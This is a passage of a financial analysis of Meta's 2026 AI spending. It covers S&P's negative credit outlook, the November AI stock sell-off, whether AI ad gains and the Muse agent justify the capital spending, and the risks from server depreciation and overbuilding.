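By October, the main complaint was how long the returns would take. Matthew Maley, chief market strategist at the brokerage Miller Tabak, told Reuters that investors increasingly realized it would take "a lot longer" than they had thought. Portfolio manager Robert Pavlik said investors were worried that the spending was "a bit of a money pit".

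Ralph Schackart of the investment bank William Blair expects investors to keep questioning how Meta finances its plans and whether it will raise more capital. But he told clients that the share sale gives Meta much more flexibility and that the company will eventually build a profitable AI business, "although the path may not be linear".

Schackart's point about future capital raises helps explain the fall in October. Selling new shares at the market price doesn't in itself make the old ones worth less, because the company receives cash of equal value. Existing shareholders lose if Meta invests the cash badly or has to sell more shares later at a lower price. On the October 21 call, Li said Meta had no specific financing plans to announce "at this time", but it announced the $95 billion plan five days later, so investors had good reason to think more might follow.

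Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, said before the October results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for them.

### S&P's warning to lenders

In early 2026, the rating agency Moody's reaffirmed its ratings of Meta's ability to repay its debts, even though it expected the company to have little or no free cash flow, according to Yahoo Finance's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)*. Moody's forecast that Meta's revenue would grow by more than 20% in 2026 and 18% in 2027, about twice as fast as the digital advertising market.

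On October 30, S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative but left the rating at AA-, the fourth-highest grade. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explains that a negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating within two years. The article also refers to a "downgrade decision", but S&P had not downgraded Meta. A one-step cut would take Meta to A+, still a strong rating.

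S&P's main measure is leverage, or debt relative to a year's earnings. S&P counts leases as debt, so renting data centers raises leverage just as borrowing does. Meta's leverage was about 0.1 in 2025, and S&P thinks it could exceed 1.0, the limit for an AA- rating, as early as 2027.

| S&P's forecast for Meta | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $140 billion | More than $225 billion | $252 billion |
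| Free operating cash flow | -$22 billion | -$71 billion | -$39 billion |

These figures come from *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (Estrada, 2026). *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, gives a 2026 deficit of $39 billion instead of $22 billion, probably because Reuters used the 2028 figure by mistake. By Meta's own measure, free cash flow totaled about minus $1 billion across the second and third quarters, and even a bad fourth quarter would not bring the year's total near minus $39 billion.

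The deficits S&P forecasts for Meta in 2026 and 2027 total $93 billion, slightly less than the $97.5 billion Meta plans to raise by selling shares. That may be why S&P expects Meta to cover its 2028 deficit entirely with debt.

In October, S&P wrote that it was now "less certain" Meta would curtail its spending as S&P had previously expected. Negative cash flow alone doesn't explain S&P's decision, because S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) had already forecast it in August for all six of the largest data center companies in both 2026 and 2027.

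S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from AI. Microsoft and Alphabet can rent out spare computers to other companies, while Meta relies on better advertising and new products such as Muse. Meta told Reuters that it "respectfully" disagreed with this view and that its credit was very strong.

S&P also lowered its outlook on Broadcom from positive to stable that week because the chipmaker increasingly depends on a few large customers, including Meta. Earlier in the year, S&P had cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk.

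### The fall in AI stocks

Meta's shares were already low when AI stocks fell sharply in November. They had traded near $742 on October 5 (Rich, 2026, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Stock Price Up 1.9%*) and lost about 15% over the month.

In the American midterm elections on November 3, voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to restrict data centers. Share prices rose the next day, then dropped on November 5. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, while Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%. The title of *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) is accurate only for chipmakers, whose index was heading for its worst day since March 2020. The Nasdaq's fall was its largest since April 2025.

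Meta's stock fell only 2-4% that day. At midday it was down 3.4%, 1.8 percentage points less than the Nasdaq, which was down 5.2%. Investors may have reasoned that having to build fewer data centers would reduce orders for Meta's suppliers but save Meta money. The restrictions would still hurt Meta's plans. Dina Powell McCormick, its president, said that building in the United States would be "harder" and that every company of this kind was considering sites abroad.

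Dan Ives of the research firm Yorkville Ives, usually an optimist, responded by moving his forecast for the peak in the industry's capital spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. He estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would not go ahead. He still expected the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, argued just before the election that limits on money, power and political support could make the boom last longer.

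Meta's shares rose and fell for the rest of November. *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Up 5.1%* (Lincoln, 2026) reports that they closed at $610.15 on November 6 and rose 5.1% the following Monday. They reached a new low for the month on November 20, according to *Meta Platforms Aktie* (2026). By November 30 they were back at about $631, close to the $630 that *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Climb 1.4%* (Griffin, 2026) gives for the day before the sell-off.

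Chip stocks did much worse, losing about a quarter of their value over October and November. AI stocks fell again on December 4, and the Nasdaq closed that day at 24,187, slightly below its November 5 close, Xinhua reported. Investors who paid $625 a share in Meta's October offering were up about 1% at the end of November, before the December 4 drop.

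## Is the spending paying off?

AI is probably making Meta's ads more effective, but nobody outside the company can show that the gains justify $135-145 billion of capital spending in a year. The 2026 results can't settle the question because much of the equipment Meta is paying for isn't in use yet. Meta cites its advertising growth, its personal agent Muse and its Muse Wonder model as signs that the spending is paying off. But its costs are growing faster than its sales, Muse hasn't produced much visible revenue, and chips may lose their value sooner than Meta assumes in its accounts.

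### How much of the advertising growth comes from AI?

Meta's revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Zuckerberg said in the company's results that "our investments are paying off". Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of the total. The number of ads rose 10% and the average price per ad rose 14%.

AI is only one of the causes. In 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026), a Chinese financial site's translation of the October call, Li attributes the extra ads to more users, heavier use of the apps and changes in how Meta places ads. She attributes the higher prices to ads working better and to an improvement in the economy since the previous year. On Meta's July call, Li gave similar causes for the second quarter, plus a boost from exchange rates, but didn't estimate how much each contributed.

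Meta's figures for ad performance come closer to isolating AI's effect. They mostly count clicks and conversions (a conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or an app install). In July, Li credited newer models with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, reports that Meta repeated both figures on October 28. Meta credited three systems: Andromeda, which handles the first step in choosing an ad; GEM, a very large model that predicts how people will respond; and GenRecs, which can match people with new ads that few others have seen.

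The standard way to isolate a model's effect is a randomized test. During the same weeks, Meta could use the old model for one random group of users and the new model for another. The economy, exchange rates and the World Cup would affect both groups equally, so the difference in conversions would come from the model. Meta may well have done this, but it didn't describe the test behind the 15.7% or say what it compared the new models with.

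The 15.7% gain is also too large to be a normal quarter's progress, and is more likely the combined effect of changes Meta made over a longer period. Four such gains in a row would raise conversions by 79% in a year, and advertisers would presumably have bid ad prices up by much more than the 12% they rose in the second quarter.

In October, Meta's engineers made an even larger claim, that GEM had raised conversions by 18.9% and the share of people who click on an ad by 12%. This claim is harder to interpret because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, they gave no baseline, period or test method. The engineers also listed conversion gains of 5.8% on Facebook and 4.1% on Instagram over the past year for "targeted users", but didn't define the term or explain how these gains relate to the 18.9%.

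Meta's results for individual changes are smaller and easier to believe.

| Gain reported by Meta | What it measured | Does it separate AI from other causes? |
|---|---|---|
| 15.7% more conversions on Facebook | Combined effect of several models, with no test described | Unclear |
| 18.9% more conversions across its apps | Effect of GEM, with no baseline or period | Unclear |
| 1% more app conversions on Instagram | Early pilots of language models in the ad system | Probably |
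| More than 4% more time watching Instagram Reels (short videos) | Effect of improvements to relevance | Probably |
| 1% more time watching Facebook Reels | Effect of a new system for finding posts | Probably |
| Over 10% more time per person on Instagram | Comparison with a year earlier | No |

The spending is probably paying off, but the evidence isn't conclusive because Meta links each of those gains to a specific change without explaining how it ran the comparison.

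In July, Li described Meta's largest single improvement to date in ranking Reels, which raised visits to Instagram by 0.15%. Time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10% over the year. Visits and time are different measures, but the large gap suggests that either Meta made many improvements or other things helped too.

Customer stories have the same problem. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp after it began using Meta's AI agent for businesses. But it compared one month with the same period a year earlier, so the 44% includes any growth in its business or in Brazilians' use of WhatsApp for shopping. The Indian clothing brand Underneat reported a 13% "incremental lift" in purchases from Meta's automated ad tools. This is better evidence, because "incremental" usually means that someone estimated what purchases would have been without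 the tools, but Underneat is still one company that Meta chose to mention.

Conversions can also overstate what advertisers gain. If a model learns to show shoe ads to people who were about to buy those shoes anyway, and Meta counts every purchase that follows an ad, conversions rise without any increase in the shop's sales. Advertisers who notice this will eventually pay less for ads.

Still, small gains are worth a lot to a company of this size. At the third-quarter pace, ads bring in $252 billion a year, so a lasting 1% increase is worth about $2.5 billion annually. There is little evidence on what it takes to get such gains. According to Rijo, Meta reported in January 2026 that it had doubled the number of GPUs that train GEM and added a new model design. Together, these raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% and conversions on Instagram by just over 1%. The next doubling will cost more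 and may produce smaller gains.

### What does Muse earn?

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can shop, manage email and calendars, and do other tasks. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in about six weeks. About a quarter of them use it on a given day, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). That is a fast start, but those roughly 2.5 million daily users are less than 0.1% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

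Zuckerberg told investors that early users were staying with Muse at more than twice the rate of early users of Threads, Meta's rival to X. This measures use directly, but people who try a new agent in its first weeks are probably keener than those who come later. It also doesn't show that Muse makes money, and EconoTimes notes that Meta has reported no separate revenue or profit for it.

Most people will use Muse for free. Meta plans to take a commission from merchants on purchases and to sell subscriptions to businesses and to people who want the best models or use Muse heavily. More than a quarter of Muse users shop with it, and their average transaction is above $200, according to MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (2026).

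Meta hasn't published its commission or how often people buy, but a hypothetical case can illustrate the scale. If a quarter of 10 million users each placed one $200 order a month and Meta took 5%, it would earn $300 million a year, about what the whole company takes in every ten hours. With a billion users who behaved the same way, it would earn $30 billion a year, a large sum even for Meta. But most of the additional 990 million users would live outside the United States and Canada, and many would have less to spend.

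A MarketWatch headline suggests that Muse could "dwarf the ad business". At a 5% commission, Muse would need to handle $5 trillion of purchases a year to match Meta's advertising revenue. Subscriptions would help, but the evidence doesn't come close to supporting the claim.

In the translation on 东方财富网, Zuckerberg puts Meta's yearly revenue per American user at several hundred dollars and expects Muse to exceed that in the long run. He clarifies that the Muse figure covers everything Muse users bring in across Meta's apps, so it would include advertising revenue that Meta already earns from them.

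Muse is also expensive to run. Zuckerberg expects its computing efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, and thinks it could be highly profitable within several years. Meta is building enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion people with Muse. The efficiency gain is still a target, and rapid growth could use up the savings. If the number of users rose a hundredfold while the cost of serving each one fell to a tenth, the total cost would be ten times as high.

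Some evidence suggests that Meta can cut such costs. Li reported that Muse models could analyze posts and ads for over 80% less per item than the older systems, with better results. But Meta measured this in offline tests rather than in its live apps, and EconoTimes notes that Meta hasn't said whether it is saving money in practice.

Muse Wonder is even harder to judge because Meta released it in mid-October, too late to add to third-quarter revenue. Meta had already begun spending money to develop it by then. Zuckerberg says the model has improved Muse's answers and led people to use the agent more. He describes training as a large fixed cost that Meta should spread over as many paying uses as possible. Meta therefore also plans to charge other companies for access to the model and for a programming tool called Muse Code.

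So far, Meta earns little from its apps beyond advertising. Other revenue from them was $1.1 billion in the third quarter, up 59%, mostly from WhatsApp business messages and subscriptions. That is under 2% of the company's total revenue. According to the summary on 东方财富网, AI businesses may start to add revenue in 2027 but will need longer to add it on a large scale. The summary doesn't attribute this forecast to anyone at Meta, so the forecast is weaker evidence than formal guidance.

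### Costs are growing faster than sales

Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, fell from 40% to 20% in a year. Gerut attributes the drop to legal payments, but these account for only about three-quarters of it. The table excludes the $9.89 billion charge for the settlement with state attorneys general.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 without the settlement |
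|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs and expenses | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | $41.7 billion |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

The 35% figure is better for judging the AI spending, because the settlement concerned teenagers' mental health. It would be too high as a measure of Meta's overall profitability, because large legal charges have become common. Meta had $2.4 billion of them in the second quarter and faces the $25 billion New Mexico penalty.

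Excluding the settlement, Meta's costs rose 36% from a year earlier, or $11.0 billion, while revenue rose 26%, or $13.4 billion. Only 18 cents of each extra dollar of revenue became operating profit. At last year's operating margin, operating profit for the quarter would have been $3 billion higher.

Costs have kept rising despite layoffs. Between the second and third quarters, Meta's workforce shrank 12%, to about 66,000, but costs grew about 9%, excluding the legal charges and severance pay already mentioned, while revenue grew 6%. Li attributed the higher infrastructure costs to cloud rental, depreciation and running data centers.

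The same figures give a crude estimate of the return. Meta spent about $108 billion on capex in the year to September 2026, and its quarterly operating income, excluding the settlement, was $2.3 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase equals $9.4 billion a year, or 8.7% of the capex. The true return could be lower, because advertising would have grown somewhat even without new servers. It could also be much higher, because many of the data centers are unfinished and the costs include work on products that have barely begun to earn money.

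Meta (2026) forecast in January that its 2026 operating income would exceed the 2025 total of $83.3 billion, and repeated the forecast in July. Operating income for the second and third quarters combined was about $9 billion lower than in the same quarters of 2025, so the first and fourth quarters have to make up the difference. Another large legal charge could easily prevent that.

Zuckerberg expects the loss at Reality Labs to narrow to about $15 billion in 2027, from $19.2 billion in 2025. But depreciation on the servers Meta is buying now will probably be several times larger than that saving.

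### If servers last three years instead of 5.5

Critics of the AI boom doubt that chips will stay valuable for the 5.5 years Meta assumes for certain servers. A GPU may still work after three years, but if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity, Meta might prefer to use its limited power for the newer chip.

If Meta spent $90 billion on servers in one year, roughly two-thirds of its 2026 capex, and put them all into use on January 1, depreciation over 5.5 years would be $16.4 billion a year, equal to 20% of Meta's 2025 operating income. Over three years, it would be $30 billion a year, or 36%. The shorter life would therefore reduce annual profit by another $13.6 billion for those three years, even though Meta paid the same price for the servers.

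To cover $16.4 billion a year from advertising alone, the servers would have to raise ad revenue by about 6.5%, not counting the cost of electricity and buildings. If the servers lasted three years, they would have to raise it by about 12%. Those gains are conceivable given what Meta reports, but the servers also have to train and run models that earn nothing from ads.

The gap grows if Meta buys the same amount every year. The table shows yearly depreciation on $90 billion of new servers each January.

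| Year | 5.5-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.4 billion | $30 billion |
| 2 | $32.7 billion | $60 billion |
| 3 | $49.1 billion | $90 billion |
| 4 | $65.5 billion | $90 billion |
| 5 | $81.8 billion | $90 billion |
| 6 | $90 billion | $90 billion |

By the sixth year the charge is the same, because depreciation eventually catches up with steady spending whatever the assumed life. But the company with longer-lasting servers is using equipment that cost $495 billion, compared with $270 billion for the company whose servers last three years. With a three-year life, Meta would have to spend $165 billion a year instead of $90 billion to keep $495 billion of servers running, so a short life would be an economic problem as well as an accounting one.

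Meta could also discover the problem late. If it assumed a useful life of 5.5 years and found after two years that the first $90 billion of servers had only one useful year left, it would have to charge the remaining $57.3 billion against profit in that year. Profits in the first two years would have looked better than they were.

Current conditions support Meta's assumption. Chips that were losing value quickly would not have attracted the above-cost offers that Zuckerberg described in July. But those offers came during a severe shortage, so they are weak evidence of what a 2026 GPU will be worth in 2030. By then Nvidia will probably have released several faster generations, and the shortage may be over.

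### What if Meta builds too much?

Meta's main answer is that it could sell its extra computing power. On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was creating a cloud business to do this (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). The business would compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About a week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). The article adds that such a business could threaten CoreWeave, which rents computing power to Meta.

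On Meta's July call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked why Meta would sell computing power while buying it from other companies. Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" inside and outside Meta. Selling some would bring in money now, and keeping the rest would let Meta develop more valuable products.

He thought it would be "foolish" to sell everything for a short-term profit, because he expects a significantly higher margin from selling access to AI models than from renting out the chips. The reasoning is sound if customers want Meta's models. Otherwise, Meta can fall back on renting out the chips, which will bring in less.

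Li presented possible sales as a way to help pay for construction while keeping computing power available for when Meta needs it. In October, Zuckerberg said Meta had yet to find the limit of what computing power could do for its core business. Neither gave a figure for the return on the next dollar spent, which an investor would need.

The plan's weakness is timing, because Meta has eager buyers now but no real surplus. It is likely to have a large surplus only if demand for AI disappoints, and then Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller cloud companies would probably have spare chips too. Suppose an hour on a GPU costs Meta $2 and rents for $3 today. If a glut pushed the rent down to $1, renting out the GPU would still reduce Meta's loss as long as the dollar covered electricity and other running costs, but Meta would lose half of what it had spent.

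Meta would also be starting behind its competitors. Zuckerberg acknowledged in July that serving large business customers was "somewhat of a new muscle" for the company, and he named no buyer, price or quantity for the computing power. S&P lowered its outlook on Meta's credit in October despite the prospect of such sales.

Meta's other safeguard is waiting to decide on the servers for 2028 and later, but that does little about any surplus it builds up in 2026 and 2027.
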